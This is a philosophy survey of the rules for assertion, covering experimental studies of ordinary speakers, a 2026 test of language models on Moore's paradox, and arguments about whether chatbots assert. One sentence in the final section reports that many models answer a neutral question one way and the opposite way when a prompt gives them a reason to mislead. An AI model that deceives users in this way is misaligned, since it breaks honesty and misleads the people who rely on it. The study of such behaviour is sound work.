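Cora can simply tell a passer-by who wants plasters that the pharmacy is open. But if a paramedic needs a drug for a patient who will otherwise die within the hour, Cora ought to mention that she has only read a notice. Cases like this suggest that speakers need better grounds when more depends on what they say.

Keith DeRose combined this idea with the knowledge rule in 2002. He holds that people must always know what they assert, but that the standards for counting as knowing vary with the conversation. In *Certainty and Assertion*, Vollet thinks the standards for "certain" vary in this way but those for "know" don't, and proposes a rule that requires certainty. Mikkel Gerken and Sanford Goldberg replace the fixed requirement of knowledge with a requirement for as much support as the conversation calls for. McKinnon's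 rule is similar, and more permissive than most. She thinks a physics teacher may tell young pupils that atoms are as the Bohr model describes them, even though the teacher knows this is false, because it is the best thing for them to learn first.

John Turri offers a way to keep the standard for assertion fixed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he ranks conjecturing, asserting and guaranteeing by how much credibility each requires. Assertion always requires knowledge. When people demand less of a speaker, the speaker is only conjecturing, and when they demand more, the speaker is guaranteeing. On this view, Cora might use the same words to the passer-by and the paramedic but perform different acts.

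The paramedic's case also has a simpler explanation. Cora ought to be more careful because somebody's life is at stake, as she ought to be if she were driving the ambulance, so the demand for extra care is not a rule of assertion. This doesn't explain why standards sometimes drop, as they seem to in gossip, but Williamson can say that people tolerate breaches of the rule when they gossip.

### The rules applied

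The table applies the main rules to the speakers in the street and to Stella. It assumes that Edith has no good reason to think the pharmacy is open, and that knowledge requires belief.

| Assert only... | Ada | Ben | Cora | Dan | Edith | Stella |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| what is true | obeys | obeys | breaks | breaks | obeys if the shop is open | obeys |
| what you believe | obeys | obeys | obeys | obeys | breaks | breaks |
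| what it is reasonable for you to believe | obeys | breaks | obeys | breaks | breaks | obeys |
| what you know | obeys | breaks | breaks | breaks | breaks | breaks |
| what you have enough support for in this conversation | obeys | breaks, unless a guess will do | obeys, unless too much depends on it | breaks | breaks | obeys |

Only Ada obeys every rule. Ben and Cora matter most, because Ben obeys a rule that requires only truth and Cora obeys one that requires only good grounds. The verdicts differ less once philosophers add to their rules. Supporters of the truth rule can derive a demand for grounds from it and call Ben careless, while supporters of the knowledge rule can allow for excuses and call Cora blameless. Both sides can then agree that Ben deserves criticism, and that Cora doesn't but must take back what she said. They disagree mainly about lotteries, Stella, and which fault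 is basic.

### Doing without assertion

Herman Cappelen (2011), in *Against Assertion*, argues that the rule philosophers have been looking for doesn't exist. He thinks there are many equally good ways to divide sayings into assertions and non-assertions, where a saying is, roughly, the expression of a complete proposition with a declarative sentence. What people expect of a saying, what it commits the speaker to and how it affects hearers all vary with the situation. Ada's answer, the pharmacist's prediction and Stella's lesson are all sayings, and on his view nobody needs to decide which of them are assertions. He also denies that any rule is essential to what these speakers do, since we can easily imagine people doing it under different rules.

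*Assertion and the Varieties of Norms* defends the opposite view, that some norms are more closely tied to assertion than others because they explain defects specific to it. Long-windedness is not such a defect, since it makes a question a poor contribution to a conversation too. Ben's lack of grounds does seem to be one. Cappelen could reply that it is a fault only because the man expected Ben to have grounds, and that people don't expect grounds for everything that is said.

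Cappelen is difficult to refute with examples, because he can attribute any fault to the expectations in force at the time. But his view affects only one of the two questions about assertion. Even if no single standard governs everything people call asserting, what Ben said was true and what Cora said was false, whatever anyone expected of them.

### How much cheating can a game survive?

A rule can be constitutive even though people sometimes break it, as the pitcher who threw illegal spitballs showed. But a game can survive only so much rule-breaking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if someone moves pawns as though they were bishops and the opponent doesn't object, they are not playing chess. Assertion seems to survive far more. A man who lies in everything he says is still asserting, even to people who know he is a liar. If the rule against lying were like the rules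 of chess, he should have stopped asserting.

Ishani Maitra has argued against comparing assertion with games, because speakers don't follow a rule like Williamson's. Ball replies in *Playing Games, Following Rules, and Linguistic Activity* that Maitra relies on a mistaken account of what following a rule involves. Assertion also differs from chess in that anyone watching can see an illegal pawn move, but a lie usually looks like an honest answer. Most liars therefore resemble a card player who cheats by hiding an ace and is certainly still playing. The comparison with card cheats helps less with known liars, who cheat in full view.

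The Encyclopedia sets out further doubts raised by Peter Pagin. Chess players rarely disagree about the rules, and when they do, they consult a rule book rather than compare intuitions about odd moves. If speakers knew what they were doing by knowing the rule for it, philosophers, who make assertions all the time, should not need decades to find the rule. Williamson's comparison with grammar partly answers this doubt, because people can speak a language for years without being able to state its rules. But fluent speakers mostly agree about which sentences sound wrong, whereas they disagree about Cora.

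Marsili (2019), in *The norm of assertion*, questions whether "constitutive" adds anything, and argues that philosophers have run together two statements:

1. To assert something is to say it while being subject to a certain requirement.
2. One must assert something only if one knows it (or it is true, and so on).

The first is a definition, which speakers can't break, while the second states a requirement that they can break, like any regulative rule. Williamson would say that his rule still differs from most regulative rules because it is essential to the act. Marsili replies with an ordinary rule of football, that a player who takes a free kick must not touch the ball again until another player has. Without that rule, football would be a slightly different game, so every rule of football is essential to it in the strict sense that Williamson needs. Calling the knowledge rule constitutive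 would then mean only that it applies to assertions directly, and not because they fall under some wider activity such as being polite.

If Marsili is right, we have no reason to expect assertion to have just one rule. Football has many, and assertion might separately require truth and grounds. A single rule may also fail to distinguish assertion from other speech acts. Someone who says "I admit that I ate all your biscuits" seems to need the same grounds as someone who says "I ate all your biscuits". Williamson's hypothesis that one rule defines assertion therefore looks doubtful, but assertions could still be subject to the knowledge rule.

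### Where a rule might come from

Defenders of constitutive rules also need to say why people have an activity with this particular rule. Ball, in *On the Normativity of Speech Acts*, offers an explanation that starts with what normally happens. By "normally" he means in the cases that explain why people go on asserting things:

1. Normally, speakers assert something only if they intend hearers to believe it.
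2. Normally, speakers have this intention only if hearers do come to believe it.
3. Normally, hearers come to believe it only if they thereby come to know it.
4. Normally, hearers come to know it only if the speaker knows it.
5. So, normally, speakers assert only what they know.

The second step relies on the idea that people would stop telling each other things if nobody believed them. Ball then argues that speakers have some reason to do what is normal, since the practice benefits them. He admits that this doesn't fully capture the force of "must", because a speaker who asserts without knowledge seems to wrong the hearer as well as act imprudently.

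The third step is the most questionable. If people keep up the practice because it is useful, true beliefs may be enough to explain its survival. Ben's answer got the man his medicine, just as Ada's would have. Ball could correctly reply that people can't rely on lucky guesses for long. That shows they need reliable speakers, but it isn't obvious that they need a rule forbidding every assertion that falls short of knowledge.

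### A rule or an aim

Marsili (2018), in *Truth and assertion*, suggests that people have mistaken truth, an aim of assertion, for a rule. In one example, Francesca has inherited a collection of rocks, which she keeps in a safe. Asked whether she owns any meteorites, she says, "Yes, I have a tiny meteorite at home." Unknown to her, thieves had taken the whole collection that afternoon. Many people feel that something is wrong with her statement because it is false, but that she did nothing impermissible in making it.

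Marsili thinks both reactions are right. The aim of a penalty kick is to score, but no rule says that players may take a penalty only if they score. A player who misses has failed without breaking a rule. Similarly, Francesca's assertion failed because it was false, but she was permitted to make it. The rule for assertion can therefore require something other than truth, such as reasonable belief. Dummett had compared truth with winning, and McKinnon had also called truth a goal, but Marsili adds a test for telling aims from rules.

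The test is whether competent and careful people typically try to meet the condition and fail. Good chess players often try to checkmate and fail, but they don't fail when they try to move a bishop diagonally. Careful speakers sometimes try to say something true and fail, as Francesca did, so truth looks like an aim.

Some rules seem to fail the test. For example, basketball teams have eight seconds to move the ball out of their own half, and players can run out of time while trying. Marsili answers that these players aren't careful in the relevant sense, because they put keeping the ball ahead of obeying the rule. They could always have made a riskier pass or let the other team have the ball.

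This answer creates a problem for the argument about truth. With much less risk of saying something false, Francesca could have said, "I inherited one, and it was in the safe when I last looked," and Cora could have said, "The notice says it's open until nine." If a careful basketball player must give up the ball to be sure of obeying the rule, a careful speaker should presumably choose the safer statement. By that standard Francesca and Cora weren't careful, and truth may be a rule after all. Marsili could relax the standard of care, but then the eight-second rule looks like an aim.

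The proposal doesn't depend entirely on the test. It explains why Cora must take back what she said without implying that she did wrong, and it needs no distinction between primary and secondary propriety. But it can't easily explain why assertions differ from guesses, which also aim at truth. Marsili accepts this and relies on some further condition to distinguish the two.

### Correctness and blame

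Much of the disagreement about Cora and Francesca depends on what "correct" means. Milić (2015), in *Asserting as Commitment to Knowing*, distinguishes two ways philosophers understand the word. On the first, an assertion is correct if and only if the speaker isn't open to criticism for making it, given the evidence they had. On the second, correctness depends on the facts, including those the speaker had no way of finding out. An assertion is correct only if competent hearers with full information would find no reason for criticism or retraction.

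Lackey's rule fits the first idea, and the truth and knowledge rules fit the second. Milić prefers the second because blame is not the only sign that an assertion has gone wrong. Someone who mistook a film crew's foam for snow would normally take back "It is snowing" on learning the truth, though nobody would blame them for saying it. Milić compares this with strict liability in law, under which people may have to pay for damage that was not their fault. The comparison doesn't settle the matter, because MacFarlane's careful dog owner also has to pay but, according to MacFarlane, broke no rule.

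One of Lackey's examples seems to support Milić's view more than her own. Toby, an American football player who has lost a contact lens, makes an illegal pass that he reasonably thinks is legal. Lackey says that the pass is not proper in any sense, and that Toby has at most an excuse. She offers this as an objection to DeRose's secondary propriety. But if Toby's pass is improper even though he isn't to blame, then in football, at least, acting correctly takes more than being blameless. Someone who thinks assertion is like a game might well say the same of Cora.

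Jonathan Kvanvig worried that a standard that depends on unknown facts can't guide anybody, because people who ask what to do want a single answer. Milić replies that people can ask themselves whether they know something before they assert it. If they reasonably think they do, it is reasonable to assert it, and if they later learn it was false, they should take it back.

Milić's two ideas of correctness look much like Dummett's two kinds of criticism, but the two distinctions don't match in every case. They do match for Cora and Ben. Cora's assertion is incorrect by the facts, and the man's complaint about it would no longer apply if he learned that the pharmacy was open. Ben is open to blame, and the complaint against him would still apply. But suppose that the notice Cora read was last year's, and that this year's hours happen to be the same. The pharmacist is well, the shop is open, and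 Cora had every reason to trust the notice. Most philosophers would say that she doesn't know the shop is open, because she is right only by luck. If somebody tells her, "You didn't know that, the notice is a year old," this criticism still applies after they learn that the shop is open. By the cancellation test, then, it concerns her saying it and not what she said, even though she isn't to blame.

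Under the knowledge rule, her assertion is incorrect by the facts even though what she said is true. Milić accepts this, and takes speakers' disclaiming of knowledge in such cases as a further sign that an assertion was incorrect. The two distinctions match only if the factual standard is truth alone. Even then, Milić's account couldn't serve the purpose Dummett had for the notion of correctness, because it already relies on the notion of truth. It identifies the relevant retractions as those that speakers make on recognising that what they said was false. Shapiro (2018), in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, sees an advantage here for philosophers who explain asserting as taking on a commitment, since they need not start from a notion of correct assertion.

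## What experiments found about speakers and language models: 2013 to 2026

Much of the dispute about rules depends on whether Cora did anything wrong in relying on the notice. Philosophers long judged such cases mostly by their own intuitions. In 2013 researchers began asking people who had never heard of the dispute, since they too make assertions and criticise one another's.

### Maria's watch

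Turri's *The test of truth* (2013) reports six experiments with adults in the United States. Five of them concern Maria, who owns so many watches that she relies on an inventory, which is extremely accurate, though she knows it isn't perfect. A dinner guest asks whether she has a 1990 Rolex Submariner, and the inventory lists one. In one version of the story she has the watch, and in the other the inventory is wrong.

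Turri asked 66 people whether Maria should tell her guest that she has the watch. When she had it, 3 per cent said no, compared with about 80 per cent when she didn't, although her evidence was the same. Turri concluded that most people hold assertions to a standard that requires truth.

In further experiments, some participants first had to say whether it was reasonable for Maria to think she had the watch, and 68 per cent of them still said that she should not claim to have it. The share did not differ significantly whether the person asking was a curious neighbour (71 per cent), an insurance appraiser (65) or a federal prosecutor (74). Turri inferred that people weren't thinking about the trouble a false answer might cause. In another experiment, participants rated from −3 to +3 how far they agreed that Maria should say she has the watch. The average was 2.26 when she had it and −0.66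 when she didn't, so the objection to the false answer was fairly mild.

Turri also let 116 people choose Maria's reply from seven options, running from "I definitely do have one" to "I definitely don't have one". The most common choice was "I do have one" if the inventory correctly listed the watch, and "I probably do have one" if it was wrong. Maria's inventory is equally imperfect in both cases, so caution about it doesn't explain the difference. A surprising number of people wanted Maria to deny having the watch, which would be a lie by the standard definition, since she believes that she has it. These participants seem to have picked the best answer given facts that they knew and she didn't, and can hardly have been asking what she was entitled to say.

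The 2013 experiments did not test the truth rule against the knowledge rule. In *Evidence and Argument*, the first chapter of his 2016 book *Knowledge and the Norm of Assertion*, Turri argues that observation and experiment together establish the knowledge rule. As Reuter and Brössel reconstruct the argument, the experiments exclude any rule that permits falsehoods, and the truth rule can't explain the patterns in conversation that Williamson pointed out.

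### "Should" and "permitted"

*No Knowledge Required* (Reuter and Brössel, 2018) makes two criticisms of Maria's story. The first is that the story mentions that she knows her inventory is imperfect, which may suggest that she ought to have checked. The second is that "should" need not express a rule. For example, a child leaves a toy in one box, and someone moves it to another while she is out. If asked whether she should look in the first box when she returns, people may well say no, because she won't find the toy there, but they wouldn't mean that looking there is forbidden.

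What a person should do is narrower than what they may do. In Markus Kneer's example, a wedding guest may be allowed to wear jeans even if it isn't true that they should. Rules of assertion concern only what a speaker may assert.

Reuter and Brössel gave 213 people a story in which Maria's inventory is an electronic database that wrongly lists the watch. When the story included the remark about the inventory's imperfection and the question was whether Maria "should" tell her guest that she has the watch, 19 per cent said yes, much as in Turri's experiments. Asking instead whether she "was permitted" to tell him raised the figure to 77 per cent. Deleting the remark but keeping "should" raised it to 63 per cent, and making both changes raised it to 88 per cent. People who said no to the original version often explained that Maria ought to have made sure. One wrote that "she couldn't say for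 sure without checking her collection".

Kneer obtained similar results with other stories. In *The norm of assertion: Empirical data* (2018), June reads a stopped station clock and concludes that it is half past five, when it is really 4.18. In *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan* (2021), Kneer gave people in those three countries a story in their own languages. Bob has good reason to think that his colleague Jill drives an American car, but she now drives a German one.

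| Study | Story | Question | Share who approved of the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turri | Inventory that Maria knows to be imperfect | should | about 20% |
| Reuter and Brössel | Database that Maria knows to be imperfect | should | 19% |
| Reuter and Brössel | The same | permitted | 77% |
| Reuter and Brössel | Database, with no mention of imperfection | should | 63% |
| Reuter and Brössel | The same | permitted | 88% |
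| Kneer (2018) | Stopped clock | should | 65% |
| Kneer (2018) | The same | appropriate or permitted | 85% |
| Kneer (2021) | Colleague's new car | should | United States 80%, Germany 75%, Japan 83% |

Most people object to the well-grounded falsehood only when the question contains "should" and the story mentions that the speaker's source is imperfect. Without that remark, majorities in all three countries thought Bob should make the statement even though it was false. People still approved of his statement more often when Jill had kept her American car, which made it true.

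Turri defended his results in *The distinctive "should" of assertability* (2017), where he had people judge whether someone should make an assertion and then rate it for truth, morality, rationality, etiquette, legality and folly. Truth predicted their judgments best. This is evidence that they weren't thinking about manners or prudence, but we would expect the same result if "should" meant "would achieve what an honest speaker wants". In *Should I say that?* (2021), Marsili and Wiegmann found that most people take statements about what someone "should say" to be about what is in that person's interest. When the researchers made the intended meaning clear, participants' answers overwhelmingly favoured rules that permit some falsehoods.

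Turri also replied to Reuter and Brössel in *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification*, where he reports that a replication failed. Reuter and Brössel had called their story almost identical to his, but in theirs Maria has already answered her guest, while in his she has only looked at the inventory. Turri's new experiments suggested that people's judgments of whether a speaker's reasons are good enough for asserting something depend on whether it is true. If so, experimenters can't just hold the speaker's grounds fixed and vary the truth, because people who learn that the database was wrong may think less of Maria's reasons for trusting it. This makes Maria's story weak evidence for either side. The problem affects Kneer's three-country study less, because large majorities there said that Bob's belief was justified even when it was false.

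### Two complaints behind one answer

The cancellation test helps to explain why the wording matters so much. Most people seem to object to Maria's claim only if she doesn't have the watch, so they are objecting to what she says, even though they were asked whether she should say it.

The word "permitted" directs attention to Maria's conduct instead. Someone could consistently think that she shouldn't say she has the watch, because it isn't true, and that she does nothing wrong if she says it. Turri and his critics may therefore have recorded different judgments, one mostly about the content and the other mostly about the speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Turri himself proposed something similar in 2014, when he held that rational belief is enough to make an assertion permissible and that knowledge makes it good. He later gave up this view.

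A supporter of the truth rule will say that Maria does break a rule, and that people who call her answer permitted are excusing her. Turri tested this idea in his last experiment. Doreen's speedometer reads 55 miles per hour, the speed limit, but a mechanic has accidentally made it inaccurate and she is really doing 60. Among people who had just agreed that she was over the limit, 97 per cent said nobody should criticise her. Only 49 per cent said there was any sense in which it was incorrect for her to drive at that speed.

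Other participants read about Robert, who tells his dinner guests that there is an 1804 silver dollar in his library, but a thief has just taken it. Of these participants, 96 per cent said nobody should criticise him, and 46 per cent found his statement in some sense incorrect. Turri calls the tendency to deny that a blameless offender broke a rule "excuse validation". He argues that since the figures for Robert match those for Doreen, people must have detected a broken rule in both cases.

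The driving story shows that "she did nothing wrong" is poor evidence that there is no rule. The high figures for "permitted" may be poor evidence too, because none of these experiments asked whether Doreen was permitted to drive at 60. If most people said she was, then saying that Maria was permitted would do little to show that no rule applied to her.

However, the match between 49 and 46 per cent doesn't establish a rule against falsehood. A false statement is incorrect whichever rules the speaker followed. People who found a sense in which it was incorrect for Robert to speak may have meant only that the coin wasn't there. A driving speed can't be false, so the two groups may have had different reasons for similar answers.

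Kneer (2018) provides some evidence that approving of a statement isn't just a way of excusing the speaker. Participants read a story about a woman who tells her husband that there is yoghurt in the fridge, and rated separately whether she was right to say so and whether anyone could reproach her. The two ratings differed both when she was wrong and when she knew there was yoghurt. Whether she had good reasons for her belief predicted approval much better than whether she could be reproached.

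### Hunches and stopped clocks

People agree about Ben much more than about Cora. Kneer (2018) invented a similar speaker, Carlos, who tells a woman at an airport that the flight to Paris leaves from gate 24. When Carlos had read this on the departures board, 93 per cent thought it was all right to say it. When he couldn't find the flight and had only a hunch, 16 per cent did, although 85 per cent accepted that he believed it. In the 2021 study, 12 per cent in the United States, 7 per cent in Germany and 2 per cent in Japan approved of saying it on a hunch. These answers are strong evidence against the belief rule.

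The airport story leaves open which gate the flight left from, so it can't show what people think of a groundless statement that turns out to be true. Reuter and Brössel tested such a case with another story about Maria. She says there is no Rolex in her safe, having forgotten that she recently saw one there. A burglar has just taken it, so she is right. Only 26 per cent said she was permitted to say this, 49 per cent said she wasn't, and the rest were unsure. In a version where she remembered the watch and wrongly said it was in the safe, 91 per cent said she was permitted to say so.

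A rule requiring only truth would predict the opposite. But the forgetful Maria is in a worse position than Ben, because she had good evidence that the watch was there, while he just had no evidence that the pharmacy was shut. Each answer on offer also came with a reason, such as that she had seen the watch lately, which may have prompted people to give evidence more weight than truth. The airport results avoid both problems and support the same conclusion.

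Another version of Kneer's stopped-clock case bears on the knowledge rule. The clock happens to show the right time when June looks at it, just as last year's notice happens to be right for Cora when the opening hours haven't changed. Here 95 per cent said that June should say it was half past five, but only 38 per cent said that she knew it. Turri had found support for the knowledge rule in experiments with such cases, but he had asked people to choose between combined answers, for instance that the speaker didn't know something but should say it. Kneer suspects that people avoided this combination because "didn't know" suggests that the speaker had no good reason. Asking the questions separately seems better.

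If the rule for asserting is about what speakers may do, these judgments fit Lackey's and Douven's rules best. Defenders of the knowledge rule can still appeal to excuses, but they have to explain away the judgments of a great many people. They can't easily use the same explanation for the lucky clock, because what June said was true and there was no mistake to excuse.

### Moorean sentences

Supporters of the knowledge rule also rely on how absurd it sounds to assert something while denying that you know or believe it. Two 2026 studies in *Cognition* tested how ordinary people react to such sentences.

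Van Elswyk and Rubio-Fernández (2026), in *Moore perspective-taking*, ran six experiments with 600 people. Participants found "It is raining, but I don't think that" more acceptable than the contradiction "It is raining, but it isn't", and less acceptable than "It is raining, but it's okay". It made no difference whether a person or a system such as ChatGPT had produced the sentence. People were more tolerant of "The train arrives at noon, but I think it won't", where the first half can report the timetable and the second half the speaker's own view, but such sentences were never as acceptable as ordinary ones.

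The results fit the view that a Moorean sentence is consistent in content but absurd to assert. Van Elswyk and Rubio-Fernández attribute the absurdity to mindreading, the ability to work out what other people think. Hearers infer from the first half that the speaker believes it, unless they can attach it to another perspective, and the second half contradicts that inference. This explanation may not need a special rule for assertion, so the absurdity alone doesn't favour the knowledge rule.

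Some philosophers hold that calling an action wrong expresses disapproval just as a statement expresses belief. If so, "Lying is wrong, but I don't disapprove of it" should sound as bad as a Moorean sentence. Soria-Ruiz and Franzén had compared the two kinds of sentence in four experiments in *Moral and Moorean Incoherencies*. Willemsen and Baumgartner (2026) tested the idea with 1,200 people in *Moral Language and Moore's Paradox*, and participants found it largely acceptable to call an action wrong without disapproving of it. So speakers seem able to make a moral claim while denying the attitude that usually goes with it, but not while denying that they believe the claim.

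### Robin's worksheet

Language models' training texts include discussions of Moore's paradox, so a model might recognise the paradoxical sentences without understanding what asserting them involves. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) investigated this possibility in 12 models: four from the Qwen3.5 family, four from K2-Horizon, three from Gemma 4, and Claude Haiku 5.5. All but the last are fairly small models with downloadable weights. Each model answered both immediately and with "reasoning", meaning that it wrote out intermediate steps first.

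Zheng and colleagues started with 200 simple propositions, such as "The side gate is closed". They turned each one into a Moorean sentence ("The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that"), an ordinary sentence ending "but that's okay", and a contradiction ending "but it isn't". They told the models that someone called Robin had sincerely made the statement and asked whether it made sense. Overall, the models accepted the Moorean sentences more often than the contradictions and less often than the ordinary sentences, as people do. Only Haiku with reasoning departed from this ranking. Rewording the Moorean sentences, or inserting words between the two halves, rarely made them more acceptable to the models, so the models weren't just matching a familiar string of words.

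The next test used the same words in a different speech act. A teacher asks each student to read out the sentence on a worksheet and add a comment. Robin's worksheet says "The side gate is closed." She says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Like an actor saying a line, Robin doesn't assert that the gate is closed, so there is nothing absurd about her disbelieving it.

| | Rise in acceptance, with reasoning | Rise in acceptance, without reasoning |
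|---|---|---|
| Moorean sentence whose first half Robin reads out | 53 points | 40 points |
| Ordinary sentence | 6 points | 15 points |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" | −4 points | 10 points |

The last sentence is a control. It is Moorean too, but "It's my turn" isn't on the worksheet, so Robin asserts both halves. If the classroom made models more lenient in general, they should also have accepted this sentence more readily. Subtracting the change for this sentence leaves a rise of 57 points with reasoning and 30 without. Most of the models therefore distinguished reading a sentence from asserting it.

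### Four situations

A model could pass this test by remembering that Moore's paradox concerns assertions. To find out whether the models work from the speaker's situation, Zheng and colleagues first set out what Robin might say in four different ones. For the gate, they look like this:

| | World | Robin's evidence | Robin's belief | Act | May she say the Moorean sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
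| 1 | The gate is closed | She checked, and it looked closed | It is closed | Asserts | No |
| 2 | The gate is closed | None | No view | Asserts | No |
| 3 | The gate is closed | She checked, and it looked closed | It isn't closed, because of a feeling | Asserts | Yes |
| 4 | The gate isn't closed | She looked, and it didn't look closed | It isn't closed | Reads out notes that say it is | Yes |

"The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" is true in situations 2 and 3. It is false in 1, where Robin believes that the gate is closed, and in 4, where the gate isn't closed. Judging what Robin may say by whether the sentence is true therefore gives the wrong answer in two situations. She shouldn't assert the sentence in 2, even though it is true, and she may read out its first half in 4 because she isn't asserting it.

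In situation 2, Robin has neither evidence nor belief that the gate is closed, so she may not assert it under either the grounds rule or the belief rule. The two rules give different results in situation 3. She has enough evidence to say that the gate is closed, and she can tell that she doesn't believe it, so the grounds rule allows the whole sentence, but the belief rule forbids it.

The "yes" in situation 3 therefore assumes a rule like Lackey's. Zheng and colleagues defend it with the example of a glass skywalk. Someone who has read the inspection reports but still expects the floor to give way might say, "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is." Defenders of the knowledge rule could answer that she can't know it is safe without believing it, or that she does believe it and is just frightened.

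To turn the table into predictions, Zheng and colleagues use the Rational Speech Act framework, in which a speaker picks words to inform a listener and the listener works back from the words to the speaker's situation. Robin can say that the gate is closed, that it isn't, that she doesn't know, or the Moorean sentence. The chance that she says *u* in situation *s* is proportional to

A(s, u) ÷ N(u)

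Here A(s, u) is 1 if the rules let her say *u* in that situation and 0 if they don't. N(u) is the number of situations in which *u* is true, so dividing by it favours more informative remarks. In situation 4, Robin may say "The gate is closed", which is true in three situations, or the Moorean sentence, which is true in two. The weights are 1/3 and 1/2, so she says the first with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.6. A listener who hears the Moorean sentence should consider only the situations in which such a speaker might say it. These are 3 and 4 under the grounds rule, and only 4 under the belief rule.

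### Predicting Robin and interpreting her

For the main test, Zheng and colleagues expanded the four situations to twelve, using the models' own suggestions about why Robin might say each thing. They asked each model how likely Robin was to make each remark in each situation and, separately, how likely she was to be in each situation, given a remark.

As the Qwen, Gemma and Haiku models described her, Robin mostly followed the belief rule. In situation 3 they expected her to say that the gate isn't closed, against her evidence. With reasoning, the K2 models' answers fitted the grounds rule as well as the belief rule. The models answered a different question from the people who disapproved of Carlos's hunch, which may explain the apparent contrast. They had to say what Robin was likely to do, and someone who believes that the gate isn't closed will probably say so, whether or not she ought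 to.

The models' interpretations of the Moorean sentence often didn't match their own predictions. For example, they judged that Robin might be in situation 3 after predicting that she wouldn't say the sentence there. Without reasoning, the model families accepted between 2 and 34 per cent of the situations that their own predictions had ruled out. With reasoning, they accepted between 27 and 58 per cent. Each of the 12 models answered in two ways, and interpretation and prediction agreed throughout in only four of the 24 cases.

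Some of this mismatch may come from the method. Zheng and colleagues treat a remark as ruled out if the model gives it less than a threshold probability, between 4 and 15 per cent depending on the model. Suppose Robin would say the Moorean sentence three times in a hundred in situation 3 and once in a thousand in any other situation. Both rates fall below the threshold, but a listener who heard the sentence should guess situation 3. A model that reasoned this way would count as inconsistent.

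The models' written reasoning gives some independent support for the conclusion. In 1,741 samples, Zheng and colleagues found no reasoning from Robin's evidence and belief to what she might assert. When the sentence had no context, 70 per cent of the samples cited the paradox, or the principle that sincere assertion implies belief, and then rejected the sentence. When a context made the sentence acceptable, the models mostly reinterpreted it, for instance as a report of what is in Robin's notes. They seem to have learned the paradox as a fact about certain sentences rather than as a consequence of what speakers must do. Zheng and colleagues warn that written reasoning needn't reflect how a model reaches its answer, and that larger proprietary models may behave differently.

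In all of these tasks, the models judged or predicted what Robin said. Zheng and colleagues did not test whether the models' own statements follow any rule of truth, belief, grounds or knowledge. A model might judge Robin perfectly and still tell a user that a pharmacy is open without any grounds, just as Ben gave directions on a hunch even though he could probably have explained why nobody should.

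## Whether AI systems assert, and what honesty requires of them: 2021 to 2026

Someone who needs a pharmacy on a Sunday evening can now ask a chatbot instead of a stranger. If the chatbot answers "The pharmacy is open" and the shop is shut, its answer is false, but it is harder to say whether anybody has asserted something false. The notice Cora read on the pharmacy door was wrong too, but a notice asserts nothing. The pharmacist asserted something by putting it up, so Cora can complain to the pharmacist. A chatbot's answer has no such obvious author, and philosophers disagree about whether the chatbot itself could be one.

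### Speaking on purpose

The plainest reason for denying that chatbots assert things is that asserting is something people do on purpose:

1. To assert something is to act.
2. Acting requires an intention.
3. A language model has no intentions.
4. So a language model asserts nothing.

*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne 2024) illustrates why assertion requires intentions with the example of ants that happen to spell out "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand. A passer-by could learn this fact from the sentence, but the ants haven't told anyone anything.

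Supporters of the third step sometimes defend it by asking whether an error could have been deliberate. A person who gives wrong directions may have made a mistake, as Cora did, or misled the stranger deliberately, as Edith did. Nobody asks whether a broken thermometer gave the wrong temperature deliberately. On this view, a language model is like the thermometer in that it either works or malfunctions, and any goals it seems to have belong to the people who built it. Some philosophers add, following Kant, that only living things have goals of their own, since even a single cell works to keep itself alive.

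The test is less decisive than it looks. Researchers have found that many models give one answer to a neutral question and the opposite answer when a prompt gives them a reason to mislead, which is hard to describe as a malfunction. Supporters of the test can reply that the reason came from the prompt, but a lie can serve a goal that came from someone else, as when an employee misleads a customer on a manager's orders.

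Butlin and Viebahn (2025) raise a different difficulty. According to Williams and Bayne, they argue that a speaker can assert things only if hearers can sanction the speaker for asserting badly. For this, hearers must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. People do keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and training on human ratings may make it sensitive to their verdicts. But a chatbot has no interests, so nothing is bad for it. Butlin and Viebahn compare it with a thermometer that recalibrates itself once enough people have pressed a button to report wrong readings, since those reports correct the thermometer without punishing it.

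### "Zoo!"

Williams and Bayne think the case that chatbots make assertions is too good to dismiss. Developers train chatbots to be informative, and people keep using them because they often are. Chatbots also seem to do different things with sentences, such as asking questions, giving warnings and telling stories, and nobody objects to falsehoods in the stories. When a user challenges an answer, a chatbot will usually defend it, explain it or take it back, much as people do with their assertions.

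Williams and Bayne therefore propose something in between, which they call proto-assertion. A toddler whose father asks what she did today may answer "Zoo!" She is doing something like what her older brother does when he says that they went to the zoo, but she may only half understand the word, and she has little idea of what other people believe or what it would mean to lose their trust. Williams and Bayne compare proto-assertion to the first few steps of a child who can't yet be said to walk. They think chatbots are proto-asserters too, though with different strengths, since a chatbot may grasp many concepts more firmly than a toddler does.

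Mitchell Green and Jan Michel had objected that nothing can be a speech act to some degree, because asserting and promising are "qualitative rather than quantitative notions". This seems too strict about children, who surely learn to assert gradually. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) rejects machine assertion for another reason, arguing that speech acts require understanding other minds, that this requires understanding causal relations, and that language models cannot understand causal relations. Williams and Bayne could answer that children under three arguably lack the same abilities. If so, the argument would exclude chatbots from full assertion but not from proto-assertion.

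### Closing the tab

One could also grant that chatbots have no intentions and deny that it matters. When an airport loudspeaker announces a new gate, passengers seem to learn about it in the same way whether a member of staff or a computer is speaking. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller use this example to defend machine assertion. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, uses the name "quasi-assertion" for speech that has no beliefs or intentions behind it but is supposed to pass on information just as assertions do. Almotahari argues that chatbots can't manage even this:

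1. A cooperative speaker has discursive respect for the hearer. That is, the speaker is disposed to take proper account of what the hearer wants from the conversation, and to act accordingly.
2. In a cooperative conversation, anybody who receives this respect owes it in return.
3. Nobody owes it to a chatbot.
4. So chatbots do not have it, and are not cooperative speakers.
5. To assert something, a speaker must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that fully successful assertions do, and this requires the ability to cooperate.
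6. So chatbots cannot assert anything.

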